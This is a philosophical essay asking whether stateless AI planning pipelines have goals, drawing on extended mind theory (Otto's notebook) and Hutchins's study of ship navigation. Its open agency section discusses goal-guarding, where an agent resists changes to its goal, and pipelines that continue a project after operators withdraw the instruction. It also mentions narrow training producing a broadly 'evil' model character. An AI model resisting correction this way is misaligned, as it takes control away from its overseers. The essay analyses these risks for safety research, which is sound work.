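# Extended mind and distributed cognition applied to AI planning pipelines without memory

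## Planning pipelines without memory, and whose goal they pursue

Some AI systems carry out long projects using parts that retain nothing from one round of work to the next. In each round, one part drafts plans, another compares them, and another carries out the chosen plan. The parts then stop, and later run again on whatever they find, including files, orders already placed, and half-finished work. Such a system can seem to have a steady purpose because it may work on one project for weeks, even though no part of it retains any trace of the earlier work. Does the purpose belong to the system as a whole, and what depends on the answer? Two older bodies of thought about people and their tools, extended mind and distributed cognition, bear on these questions.

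The extended mind thesis is the claim that things outside a person's body can be parts of that person's mind when they play the right role. Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave it its current form in their 1998 article "The Extended Mind". The article's best-known example is Otto, a man with a poor memory who writes what he learns in a notebook and looks it up when he needs it. Sean Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, describes the thesis as functionalist, meaning that what makes something a belief is what it does, wherever it is. On this view, an address in Otto's notebook is one of his beliefs, just as an address that someone else has memorized is one of theirs.

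Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that treats people and their tools as one system that processes information. It originated at the University of California, San Diego. A standard case is ship navigation, in which researchers study the crew and the ship together. Trott adds that describing a crew this way does not commit anyone to a group consciousness. Unlike the extended mind thesis, the approach does not need a central person whose mind the tools extend, so it fits a set of AI components more easily. But it also supports weaker conclusions, since a good account of how a crew works out the ship's position may leave open whether the crew as a whole has any goals.

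### One planning cycle

Suppose a company uses a planning pipeline to build a factory. A control program starts the proposer and gives it a statement of the task (finish the factory by June, within this budget) and a description of the world state. The world state is everything outside the components that lasts between cycles and that they can read, including survey data, stock lists, contracts, and the foundations already in the ground. The proposer returns, say, twenty plans. The control program passes these and the same description to the evaluator, which scores each plan. The executor receives the top-scoring plan and carries out its next part, perhaps by ordering steel. The order changes the world state, the components lose their working data, and the cycle ends.

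The next morning, the control program starts the proposer again with a description that now includes a steel order. If the components are stateless, nothing else connects the two mornings.

Let *s* be the world state and *g* the task statement. The proposer and evaluator together turn *s* and *g* into a chosen plan *p*. The executor, along with the weather, the suppliers and everything else that acts on the site, turns *s* and *p* into the next world state. No term represents anything the components retained, so if two different histories end in the same *s* and *g*, the probabilities of everything the pipeline does next are the same in both. The outcomes themselves may differ because generative models usually take a random seed as well. A human site manager often breaks this rule. She may press on with the east wing because she promised it to somebody in March, even if the files don't mention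 the promise. The pipeline can keep such a promise only if *s* or *g* includes some record of it.

Real systems approach this pattern to different degrees. Geoffrey Huntley's *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* describes the simplest, a one-line script that repeatedly feeds the same prompt file to a coding program. Because the prompt stays the same, each run can build on earlier runs only through the files they left behind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has described a fuller system for building software. Its planner expands a request of a few sentences into a specification, its generator writes the application, and its evaluator clicks through the running application and grades it. The components communicate by writing files for one another.

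That system was not memoryless throughout, however. Statelessness between cycles is a design choice, and engineers reverse it when it no longer helps. In an earlier system, Anthropic's engineers had used context resets, clearing the model's context and starting a fresh agent with a handoff document. They did this partly because the model they were using tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it treated as its context limit. A later model mostly stopped doing this, so the engineer who built the three-part system dropped the resets and ran the agents as one continuous session, with automatic summaries of older material.

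### What "stateless" means

A language model produces its output from its weights, the numerical parameters fixed by training, and its context, the text a program supplies for each call. The weights stay the same between calls, but the context starts empty. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's interface for developers is stateless by default, so a developer who wants to continue a conversation must resend all of it with each request. The developer can also write the model's earlier replies, so the model continues from whatever text it receives, whether or not it produced that text. A trial feature now lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation until five minutes after the last request, but this does not add the text to the weights.

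A stateless model still has knowledge stored in its weights. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), a framework for describing systems built around language models, classes the weights as implicit procedural memory, roughly like a person's knowledge of how to ride a bicycle. Fixed weights can also carry a tendency into every call. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss the finding that further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can push a model into a broadly "evil" character across unrelated contexts. A proposer with such a tendency would favour the same kind of plan every morning without remembering that it had done so before. Without outside help, however, it could not take up a particular project on Tuesday and still have it on Wednesday.

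A pipeline without memory can still have a rich internal state while a call is running. As a model works through a text, it stores intermediate results for each word or word-fragment and uses them for all the later ones. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at the 101st fragment draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. They use this against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who holds that successive steps of a conversation share only the transcript and the weights, too little for any lasting mind to span them. Their reply has force within a single conversation, but it doesn't help with a pipeline that starts each cycle from a fresh context, because the links end when the call ends. Such a pipeline doesn't even keep the transcript between cycles unless something saves it.

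Researchers disagree more sharply about how far external storage can make up for a model's lack of memory. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents built on language models remain "ontologically stateless" even with external memory and tools. An agent in the normal sense, they say, should persist across separate runs, and when a program feeds old text back to a model, any apparent persistence depends on how somebody selected and edited the text. By contrast, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* describes such an agent as having a working memory, a data structure that persists between model calls and holds, among other things, the agent's active goals.

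Both accounts agree about the model but differ on whether the data structure is part of the agent or part of its surroundings. The conclusion that the *agent* stays stateless seems to depend on the assumption that its files lie outside it, which a defender of the extended mind would contest. Perrier and Bennett also object that small changes in the wording of a prompt can produce large changes in what the model does. This objection applies whether or not the files are part of the agent, and it suggests that a goal stored as text may be less stable than the text itself.

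### Open agency

Pipelines of this kind matter to AI safety largely because of a proposal by Eric Drexler, writing at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. He observes that discussion of AI control has centred on the unitary agent, a single system that has goals, forms plans internally and perhaps secretly, and acts on them. He proposes "open agencies" instead, in which people give goals as prompts to a variety of generative models, which return many plans. Independent critics help compare and select the plans. Separate task-oriented agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, within budgets and schedules, while further monitoring guides revisions.

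Drexler's scheme defines roles, and he allows that arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of them, so safety has to come from dividing the work and from the checks between the parts. The scheme does not require stateless components, but they suit it because a planner that starts afresh brings no earlier commitments.

Lasting goals most directly affect the part of the safety case about correction. An agent with its own goal may try to prevent changes to that goal (goal-guarding), because changing it usually makes the original goal less likely to be achieved. Drexler contrasts such an agent with a planning model, which responds to a goal as a prompt, so an operator who wants a different goal writes a different prompt.

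This reasoning takes the components one at a time. If the assembled pipeline had a lasting goal that none of its prompts contained, the operators could replace the prompt and find that the old project continued, and inspecting each component separately might reveal nothing wrong. Half-finished work is one possible cause. If completing the east wing scores best every morning simply because the wing is nearly complete, the pipeline will keep building it under a prompt that never mentions it. This is state-driven persistence, which means continuing a project only because its half-finished state makes continuing the best choice now. Saying that the pipeline has the goal of building the wing is a further claim, and saying that it would guard that goal is another, since a project can continue without anything acting to protect it.

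### Records and directives

Some of what persists between cycles describes how things are, and some specifies how they are to be. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrates this difference in her book *Intention* with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word, but they differ in what counts as a mistake. If the man has "butter" on his list but buys margarine, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance", as the passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* puts it. If the detective writes "butter" for the same purchase, his list is wrong. Michael Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on the book, explains that the detective would correct his mistake by changing his list, and the shopper by changing what is in his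 basket.

The shopper's list is a directive, a stored item whose role is to make the purchases match it, while the detective's list is a record, whose role is to match the purchases.

Philosophers usually call this a difference in direction of fit. Many credit Anscombe with a thesis about mental states, that beliefs should fit the world and the world should fit desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces that attribution to John Searle in 1975 and points out that her passage doesn't discuss beliefs or desires. The narrower reading of her passage is more useful for a pipeline, because it lets one classify a file without first deciding whether anything involved has a mind.

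Anthropic's systems contain both directives and records. In the three-part system, the generator and evaluator agreed on a "sprint contract" before each stretch of work. One such contract, for a game maker, had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The contract was a directive, because when the application departed from it, the evaluator filed bugs against the application. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a different system, in which a session log lists everything that has happened and is kept outside the program that calls the model. If that program crashes, a replacement reads the log and resumes from the last event. The log is a record, so any mismatch between it and what happened would be an error in the log.

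Whether an item is a record or a directive depends on how it is used, not on its filename. If the evaluator had dealt with a missing feature by deleting it from the contract, the contract would have been used as a record, as a shopping list would be if the shopper crossed out "butter" and wrote "margarine". Many files contain both kinds. On a checklist with four of nine items ticked, the ticks are a record and the unticked items are directives. A half-poured foundation affects the next cycle but is neither a record nor a directive, because it can't be wrong about anything and leaving it unfinished is not a failure to comply with it.

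### Where the goal is stored and who has it

It is easy to run three questions together:

- Where is the information that lets the work continue?
- Where is the goal?
- Who or what has the goal?

Anscombe's shopper shows the difference between where information is held, where a goal is recorded and whose goal it is. The information about what is for sale is on the shelves, and the goal of buying butter is on his shopping list. She notes that the list bears the same relation to the purchases whether the man wrote it himself, expressing his intention, or his wife gave it to him as an order. An observer could therefore establish from the list, the man and his basket that the list is a directive, and still not know who wanted the butter bought.

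Arguments about pipelines can go wrong at each of these points. "No component stores the goal, so the system has none" draws a conclusion about ownership from a fact about storage. "The goal is in the task file" may be true, but the file can record a goal without having it, just as a shopping list can record a desire for butter without having that desire. And a building site full of information about a half-built wing may contain no goal, only a situation in which finishing the wing is cheap.

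The goal could belong to a single component, the stored item, the pipeline as a whole or the people who run it. A component makes the choices, and its training may give it constant leanings, but it doesn't retain any particular project. The stored item preserves the project but does nothing by itself. The people wrote the task and can usually stop the work, so it is natural to say the goal is theirs as long as the pipeline is doing what they asked, but much less so if the project continues after they have withdrawn the instruction. The pipeline as a whole both preserves the project and acts on it, though whether it is enough of a unit to have goals is the point in dispute.

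When the components are language models, it is unclear what counts as a component. Beckmann and Butlin review the candidates for what a mind in such a system would be, if there were one. The model, as a set of weights, is an abstract object that behaves very differently in different contexts. A piece of hardware may serve many conversations at once, and a single conversation may move between data centres in different states. Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs through one conversation, but they also take seriously two views on which the character a model adopts helps to distinguish one individual from another. In a pipeline that opens a fresh context for every call, a virtual instance would last for only one call, so it could not be what pursues a project that takes weeks.

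*How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability, counts agents by coherent bundles of beliefs and desires rather than by hardware. By that principle, seventeen running copies of Claude might be one agent or seventeen, depending on how well their beliefs and desires cohere. An agent could also survive the replacement of all its original parts. A whole pipeline could therefore count as one agent, though the difficulty would then be identifying the beliefs and desires.

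Chalmers, who co-wrote "The Extended Mind", has made the nearest existing proposal to a bearer that outlives its components. His *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* argues that the partner in such a conversation is a virtual entity bound to a thread of conversation-based memory. As Beckmann and Butlin explain the view, a thread is a sequence of virtual instances, each taking over the context of the one before, and it can survive a change of model midway. In the factory pipeline, each morning's proposer takes over a building site and some files. It is unclear whether a site can serve the same purpose as a conversation. A conversation contains what the earlier instances put into words, but a site also contains the effects of suppliers, weather and other people. The extended mind thesis would also need adjustment, since Clark and Chalmers argued from the case of a man who exists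 both before and after he uses his notebook.

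## Otto's notebook: when an outside record counts as part of a mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998) discuss the computer game Tetris in *The extended mind* before they introduce Otto. Tetris players steer falling shapes into slots, and they can turn a shape on the screen by pressing a button or imagine it turning. According to figures Clark and Chalmers cite from David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, a quarter turn takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including 200 to select it, and about 1,000 in the imagination. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so pressing it is part of their thinking.

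Now suppose a player has a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. Clark and Chalmers think the implant's work would be part of the player's thinking, and that the button differs only in being outside the head. They generalize this into the parity principle: a part of the world is part of someone's thinking if it does something we would call thinking without hesitation when it happened in the head.

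Someone could accept all this about processing and still hold that beliefs are entirely in the brain. Otto is their answer to that position.

### The argument from Otto

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in the notebook he always carries, and walks there too. The argument runs roughly as follows:

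1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind. Most of anyone's beliefs lie unused in memory in this way.
2. What makes this a belief is its role. It is there when she needs it, and together with her wish to see the exhibition it explains where she walks.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook has the same role for him.
4. The fact that one is inside the skin and the other outside cannot settle the matter by itself, because whether location matters is the point in dispute.
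5. So Otto, too, believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and the entry is part of what his belief consists in.

Clark and Chalmers add a double of Otto, identical to him from the skin inwards, whose notebook lists the museum on 51st Street because of an old mistake, so he walks there. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs although nothing inside them differs. A planning pipeline can produce a similar case, since the same stateless components build different factories when run on different task files. But a music player also behaves differently with a different disc, and nobody concludes that it has beliefs about music. So the double supports the argument only if the notebook entry already has the role of a belief.

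The most common objection, Clark reports in *Memento's Revenge*, is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook until he looks it up and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street. Clark replies that Inga could be described the same way, as believing that her memory holds the address and then consulting it. Nobody describes her that way, because she uses her memory without having any beliefs about it, and after long habit Otto uses his notebook just as unreflectively. This seems right about Otto, but it depends on the habit. A man who bought his notebook yesterday, and has to remind himself that he owns one, fits the objector's description quite well.

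Clark and Chalmers accept that many outside stores would not count as parts of anyone's mind. They pick out four features of Otto's case:

- **Constancy:** he rarely acts on a matter the notebook covers without consulting it.
- **Access:** he can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Trust:** he automatically endorses what he finds.
- **Past endorsement:** he consciously endorsed the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

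Clark and Chalmers are least sure of the condition that a person must have consciously endorsed the information in the past, since someone might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Clark's later list omits this condition. He uses the other three to exclude a book in his home library and mobile access to Google, the latter because people do not automatically endorse what they find there.

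The philosopher Robert Rupert argues that the past-endorsement condition poses a dilemma. If we keep it, the endorsing that goes on inside the person has a special status, and the notebook starts to look like an aid to a mind that is somewhere else. If we drop it, a person's beliefs may include every entry in a telephone directory that they would readily consult and trust.

### Coupled to a mind, or part of one

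Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* by asking, as a joke, why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. They suggest Clark would answer that it was coupled to the mathematician. They argue that a causal connection between two things does not make one part of the other. The neurons that make a muscle contract, for example, are connected to the muscle but are not part of it. Adams and Aizawa call the step from "connected to a thinker" to "part of the thinker" the coupling-constitution fallacy.

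Adams and Aizawa argue that whether something is part of a thinker's cognitive apparatus depends on its own nature, so the debate needs a theory of what distinguishes cognitive processes from others. They propose that a cognitive process must involve non-derived content, which is meaning that does not come from a convention. A thought about a tree has such content, but the written word "tree" has meaning only because English speakers use it in a certain way. They also require causal processes of the kinds that psychologists find in brains. Human memory shows regular effects, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list, and they see little chance of finding comparable laws for people combined with notebooks, string and DVD players. They allow that extended minds are possible but claim that human beings with their present tools do not have them.

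Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, compares the pencil in the joke to a neuron. A single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think there is a spiral in front of it, but it can be part of a system that does. Clark therefore sees little sense in asking whether a pencil or a neuron is cognitive by itself. He asks instead when an object belongs to a cognitive system and when the system merely uses it, and he and Chalmers offered their conditions as an answer to that question. To address meaning, he imagines Martians whose brains store images of printed pages and read them later. The stored words would have their meaning by convention, but we would still count the store as part of the Martians' memory. Otto's inscriptions likewise need no meaning of their own, provided that states with such meaning are involved when he reads them.

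This answers the charge of a simple fallacy, because Clark and Chalmers never argued that any connection would be enough, but it does not show that they chose the right conditions. Aizawa has continued to press the charge. In a later abstract, reproduced in Man Without Qualities' *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited* (2012), he says that defenders of extended cognition underestimate how often even the simplest versions of the argument appear in their literature.

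In Clark's reply, the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind because it is attached to a system that can already think, and Otto provides whatever non-derived meaning the whole arrangement needs. A pipeline's task file could become part of a cognitive system in the same way only if that system already existed. A language model might be such a system while it runs, but the argument from Otto gives no reason to think so.

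### The embedded view

A person can accept everything Clark and Chalmers report about Otto's behaviour and still hold that his mind is entirely in his head. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, defends the embedded view, on which thinking depends heavily, and in ways that researchers had not expected, on outside things that are not parts of it. His example is a man who wants to speak to his best friend in a room where nobody else is present. The man could keep a detailed mental picture of the room and search it for a match with his memory of the friend, but looking for the only thing that moves takes much less effort. The room makes his problem easier, and a psychologist who ignored it would credit him with calculations he never performs, but none of this makes the room part of his thinking.

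Wheeler illustrates the difference with someone doing a jigsaw puzzle, who turns the pieces over by hand to see how they might fit together. Both views accept that handling the pieces helps. But if the thinking is extended, the pieces are physically part of it, in the same sense as the person's neurons.

Rupert thinks people move from the embedded view to the extended one because they cannot fully understand a person's thinking without studying the person's surroundings. He replies that one also has to know about the German economy of the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion. He concludes that if the embedded view explains the same facts, we should prefer it because it requires fewer changes to what cognitive scientists already accept.

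Clark and Chalmers also appeal to simplicity. They say that explaining everything Otto does through his beliefs about his notebook takes "one step too many". But they measure simplicity by the steps needed to explain one man's walk, while Rupert measures it by the revisions needed to a science, so each view can be simpler by its own measure. Otto goes to 53rd Street on both accounts, so observing him further would not decide between them. In *Curing Cognitive Hiccups*, Clark later argues that the conservative view threatens to obscure much of value in the relevant cases. This is a claim about which description will be more productive for research, and research could support it for some tools and not for others.

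Another of Rupert's objections matters more for pipelines. According to a 2007 reading note on Clark's defence, Rupert holds that cognitive science depends on taking the stable, persisting human individual as its subject and risks a great deal if it stops. For human beings, this gives the embedded view an obvious boundary at the edge of the organism, but a pipeline has no such edge. One could draw the line around each call to a model, as Perrier and Bennett in effect do, or around the components and the files together. The preference for conservative theories helps little here, since there is no established science of such subjects to conserve. If the subject has to persist, it could be the weights, the files, the control program or the people in charge, but not the model call that does the planning.

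### Whether a wish can be in a notebook

In Clark and Chalmers's example, Otto's notebook contains records. They explain his walk to the museum by a belief that is partly in the notebook and a desire to see the exhibition, which he feels at the time. Even if they are right, they have shown only that an outside record can belong to a mind whose wishes are in the head. For a pipeline's goal to count as part of a mind, they would also have to show that an outside directive can be one of that mind's wishes or intentions.

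They touch on this possibility once, suggesting that the waiter at a favourite restaurant might store a customer's beliefs about his favourite meals, and that one might even call this extended desire. Anscombe's distinction counts against calling it desire. If the customer no longer likes fish and the waiter keeps bringing it, the waiter is mistaken about what the customer likes, so he had stored a record of a desire. If it had been part of the desire itself, the customer would in some sense still want the fish.

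The form of their argument also allows it to cover more than beliefs. They say that beliefs and desires both get their character from their role in explaining action, and Gertler's discussion of the argument mainly concerns "particular beliefs and desires" together. A parallel case for intentions is easy to construct. On Monday Otto writes "Friday: see the exhibition" and forgets about it. On Friday he reads the entry and goes. Inga makes the same decision on Monday and remembers it on Friday. If Inga intended all week to go, the argument seems to imply that Otto did too.

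One difficulty is that Otto can trust an address just by taking it as true, but trusting an instruction takes more. He could believe that he wrote "see the exhibition" on Monday and no longer care about going, in which case the entry would record an intention he no longer has. For the entry to work as a current intention, he also needs a standing willingness to carry out what he has written, and that willingness is in Otto rather than in the notebook. A defender can fairly answer that Inga needs something similar, since she could remember a decision and no longer be prepared to act on it. So the parallel holds up reasonably well for intentions, which people form at one time, store, and carry out at another.

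The case for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind is weaker for desires than for beliefs. Inga's wish to see the pictures may lead her to notice a poster on Wednesday, or to turn down an invitation that clashes. Otto's entry has no effect until he reads it. Clark admits a similar contrast for beliefs, since biological memories shift and merge while stored and notebook entries do not. He holds that only what the entries contribute on retrieval matters. That is harder to maintain about a desire, because much of what a desire does happens when nobody is consulting it.

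Joseph Heath and Joel Anderson's essay "Procrastination and the Extended Will" applies the idea to self-control, which people often manage by arranging their surroundings in advance. Someone who finds it hard to get up puts the alarm clock on the far side of the room. A man going to a party gives his car keys to a friend. These arrangements fit badly with the conditions on Otto's notebook, even though they look like the best candidates for a will that is partly outside the person. The friend is useful because the man will want his keys back at midnight. The man no longer endorses the arrangement when it takes effect, so the trust condition fails. The embedded description seems better here, because the man's will has changed and his friend is holding him to what he wanted earlier.

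A task file in a pipeline is more like Otto's Friday entry than the car keys, because each morning's proposer starts with no plan that conflicts with the file and works towards whatever the file specifies.

### The four conditions in a pipeline

How well the factory pipeline's files and unfinished building meet the conditions depends a good deal on who is meant to read them.

The pipeline never plans without its task statement and a description of the site, so its reliance on them is more constant than Otto's reliance on his notebook, which he doesn't take into the shower. But Clark and Chalmers also say that if Otto consulted a guidebook just once, we would be much less inclined to credit him with a standing belief. A single call to the proposer reads the file once and ends, so the file is like the guidebook for that call and like Otto's notebook only for the pipeline as a whole. Clark and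 Chalmers mention that constancy could be read as a matter of present dispositions, without any history. The pipeline passes easily on that reading, but none of its components does.

Access raises fewer problems. Whatever the control program puts into the model's context is available at once. The rest of the world state is available only as far as somebody has surveyed it, so the model can't take account of a crack in the foundations that no description mentions. Clark and Chalmers imagine a woman, Lucy, whose memory is only slowly linked to the rest of her mind, and they still credit her with beliefs. They become reluctant only if she has to struggle for the information and gets mixed results. By that standard, the files meet the condition, but the building meets it only where it has been surveyed.

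It is harder to say whether the pipeline trusts its files. If the proposer and evaluator both work from the same description and nothing checks it, they act as though it were true. Otto's trust involves more than this, because he could withdraw it if he noticed a page in someone else's handwriting or an address that contradicted something he remembered. A stateless component can compare an entry with the general knowledge in its weights, and might well flag a steel order dated 1870, but it has no memory of the project to check a false report about last week against. For the project's history, then, trusting the file is no different from having nothing else to go on.

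The philosopher Kim Sterelny's objection to the original argument also applies here. He says notebooks are in a shared space where other people can deceive us, so we guard against deception there in ways that we do not with our own memories. Clark replies that people often accept what they perceive without checking, and that a case for an extended mind can be made where they do. A careful engineer will have the evaluator compare the stock list with the site before relying on it, but by Clark's standard every such check makes the list less like Otto's notebook. Drexler's open agency, with its independent critics, would meet this condition less well than a carelessly built pipeline.

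The pipeline meets the past-endorsement condition least well. The people who run the factory project consciously endorsed the task statement when they wrote it, but that is a reason to call the goal theirs. An earlier call to the proposer produced yesterday's plan, and an earlier call to the evaluator gave it the highest score. This might count as endorsement, but calling it conscious would assume an answer to a very large question, and today's components did not exist then. Nobody endorsed the half-built wing as information. This sharpens Rupert's dilemma. If the condition is kept, it favors treating the stored goal as the operators'. If it is dropped, little prevents anything that lasts overnight and affects the next plan, including the half-built wing, from counting as part of the pipeline's mind.

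### A notebook without Otto

Constancy and past endorsement both presuppose someone who was there before. Clark's example in *Memento's Revenge* shows how little that person may need to remember. Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, cannot form new memories, and he pursues his wife's killer using notes, annotated photographs and tattoos. He is about as close to a stateless component as a human character can be. Yet he wants to find the killer even when he isn't looking at a tattoo, so his notes only need to record the state of the investigation. In the factory pipeline, the file has to record both the state of the work and the reason for doing it.

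Clark gives some reasons to think that an extended mind does not need such a centre. Keith Butler had objected that the brain always has final control over what a person does, so the notebook cannot be part of the real cognitive system. Clark applies the same rule inside the head. If only the frontal lobes have final control, the mind shrinks to the frontal lobes, and if no part of the brain has it, the mind disappears. He adds that stored knowledge never makes decisions, yet a person without it would be only a bundle of control processes. By the same reasoning, a pipeline does not need a component in overall control to count as an extended mind.

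But this reasoning shows only that a system can work without one part in charge, not that the pipeline is a system. Clark, quoted in *Enculturating the Supersized Mind*, says that human thinking is not "organism bound" but is, in most and perhaps all real cases, "organism centered", and that the biological brain controls how the wider system is assembled. His account of what binds a tool to its user also relies on a lasting individual. According to Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, Clark looks for inner processes that learning and practice have shaped to rely on certain information being available outside. Otto developed his habits around his particular notebook. Training may have made a language model good at reading task files in general, but no component of the pipeline has adapted to this factory's file.

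A small hotel keeps a notebook at its front desk. Each night an agency sends a different clerk, who reads it, does the next job on the list, writes down what happened, and never returns. During a shift, the notebook gives the clerk beliefs and intentions about the hotel. At noon, when the desk is empty, does anyone intend to have the boiler repaired? If the owner wrote the list, she does. If she died last year and the agency still sends clerks, the repairs may go on as before, but the argument from Otto does not establish whose intention the clerks now carry out, because it starts with a man and concerns how far he extends.

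Clark and Chalmers might appeal to their last and boldest suggestion, that Otto himself is best regarded as a combination of organism and notebook. If a self can consist partly of stored items, perhaps it could consist of stored items and a succession of readers. But they support the suggestion by pointing out that Otto would lose his deep psychological continuity without his stored beliefs. Although the hotel desk has a continuous list, we are still trying to find out whether it has any psychology to be continuous.

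In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher propose a condition that applies to the whole system and does not depend on a person within it. They reject the charge that the main argument for the extended mind commits the coupling-constitution fallacy, but hold that thinking spreads across a tightly coupled system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what its states mean. On a modest reading, a pipeline would have begun to meet this condition if it found that its stock list did not match the site, corrected the list and revised the plans that relied on it. On a stricter reading, someone would have to be answerable for the mistake, and at present the operators are.

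Blomberg reaches a similar conclusion from distributed cognition. Often no single organism controls a system of people and equipment, and he argues that the principles used to extend a mind beyond the body do not straightforwardly show that such a system is an agent. Treating the system as an agent, and its processing as its own thinking, requires a separate argument for its agency.

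## The ship's navigation team: whether a crew and its tools have goals of their own

Unlike Otto's case, which centres on one person, a ship's navigation team consists of several people and many instruments. In *Cognition in the Wild*, the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1995) treats the people and instruments together as one system that computes and thinks. He had gone aboard a US Navy ship in 1980 to study the people who ran its steam engines, and when he began to study navigation in 1984, he still expected to be studying individual minds. He saw how much it mattered that the thinking was spread across the team only after his first period at sea.

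If Hutchins is right, a pipeline of stateless components might also think as a whole, but that alone would not mean it had a goal.

### The fix cycle

One person can navigate a ship in open water. Near land the work can be too much for one person, so a team repeatedly "fixes" the ship's position, which means marking it on the chart. In *Review Symposium*, a set of reviews of Hutchins's book, Keller and Bazerman (1996) describe a team of up to ten people who usually fixed the position every three minutes.

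At a signal over the telephone, two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, turn to landmarks that the plotter has chosen. Each looks through an alidade, a telescopic sight with a scale that follows the ship's gyrocompass, and reads the landmark's bearing, its direction in degrees clockwise from north. They report the numbers over the telephone. On the bridge, a recorder writes them in the bearing log and repeats them aloud. The plotter, standing beside him, sets each number on a protractor-like tool called a hoey and draws a line through the landmark on the chart. The lines cross at the ship's position.

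Suppose a lighthouse stands two nautical miles due east of a water tower, and the ship is to the south. One bearing taker reports 315 (north-west) for the tower, and the other reports 045 (north-east) for the lighthouse. On a grid with the tower at the origin, *x* running east and *y* running north in nautical miles, the first bearing places the ship on the line *y* = −*x* and the second places it on *y* = *x* − 2. The lines cross at *x* = 1, *y* = −1, so the ship is one nautical mile south of the midpoint between the landmarks. The plotter finds the same position without algebra by drawing the two lines.

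Suppose the recorder writes 054 instead of 045. The two lines still cross, about 400 metres from the ship's real position, and nothing on the chart looks odd. Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error* that two lines are enough to locate the ship, but a fix always has three, which in practice form a small triangle. A wrong bearing makes the triangle bigger. If the third landmark were due north of the ship, the mistaken 054 would produce a triangle with one side about 500 metres long, and the plotter would see at once that something was wrong.

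The direction of the lighthouse is first the angle of a telescope, then three spoken digits, then ink in a log, and finally a pencil line on the chart. Each person's step is easy, and the steps in the right order compute the ship's position. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a set of notes on Hutchins's study, distinguishes temporary readings, such as the one on the sight, which the next reading replaces, from the permanent record on the chart.

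Some of the team's knowledge is built into its timetable. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, which summarizes an earlier chapter by Hutchins, mentions the "three-minute rule", in which dividing the number of yards covered in three minutes by 100 gives the approximate speed in knots. The rule works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, but a sailor can use it for years without knowing this.

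All these bearings and lines are records, and the crew corrects any that don't match the world. The directives come from naval regulations and from the officer responsible for the ship's movement, who uses the fixes to decide where to steer. So the best-known part of Hutchins's study is much more about how a team comes to know something than about what the team wants.

### Who understands the numbers

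Bearing takers often work like people reading a meter. Seifert and Hutchins observe that a bearing may be only three digits to a bearing taker, and the plotter has to recover the direction those digits represent. As a result, bearing takers make mistakes they could have caught by thinking about where the landmark was. The researchers suggest giving bearing takers a full 360-degree display as a reminder.

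The teams made a surprising number of errors but detected and corrected virtually all of them before they affected the result. One reason is that sailors start with the simplest jobs, such as taking bearings, and move up to plotting, so the person who receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it and can guess what went wrong. On some ships, an evaluator watches the work without doing the calculations. If he joined in, the team might make fewer errors but would probably catch fewer too. A pipeline's designers face a similar choice when they decide whether a capable model should write plans or check them.

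A pipeline can imitate the crew's overlapping knowledge by using one model in several roles, so that the evaluator has all the knowledge the proposer has. But Seifert and Hutchins also list a difference in perspective among the things that help people notice errors. The plotter notices what the bearing taker misses partly because he uses the bearing for a different purpose. Two copies of one model may not differ enough in this way.

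### When the gyrocompass failed

An alidade gives true directions only while the gyrocompass is working. On one ship entering harbour, an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass. Without it, a bearing taker can measure only the angle between the landmark and the ship's bow. Somebody then has to add the ship's magnetic compass heading and two corrections, one for the ship's own magnetism and one for the difference between magnetic and true north.

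In an invented example, the lighthouse is 65 degrees from the bow, the compass heading is 325, and the corrections are 3 and 12. These add up to 405, and subtracting a full circle of 360 leaves 045, the same bearing as before. With three landmarks, each fix would take nine additions. If one person first adds the corrections to the heading, and the heading holds steady, the same fix takes only five. How the crew divides the arithmetic therefore affects how fast it can work.

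Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, reports that the team searched rather chaotically for ways to calculate and share the work, then settled into a stable arrangement. In retrospect, it was the sort of solution one would hope a designer would produce, but nobody designed all of it. Some parts seem to have come from conscious reflection, while the division of mental work arose as each person adapted to what looked like the demands of their own task. The participants may have recognized and learned the arrangement once it existed, but Hutchins concludes that the organization itself discovered the solution before any of them did.

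This case is a good starting point for arguing that a crew has a mind of its own. Rupert (2011), in *Empirical Arguments for Group Minds*, counts the argument from "individually unintended effects" as one of the two main kinds of positive argument for group cognition. But unintended effects are also common where nobody would infer a group mind. For example, drivers who each brake a little too hard can cause a traffic jam that moves backwards along a motorway. Hutchins could fairly reply that the crew's arrangement, unlike a traffic jam, solved a problem.

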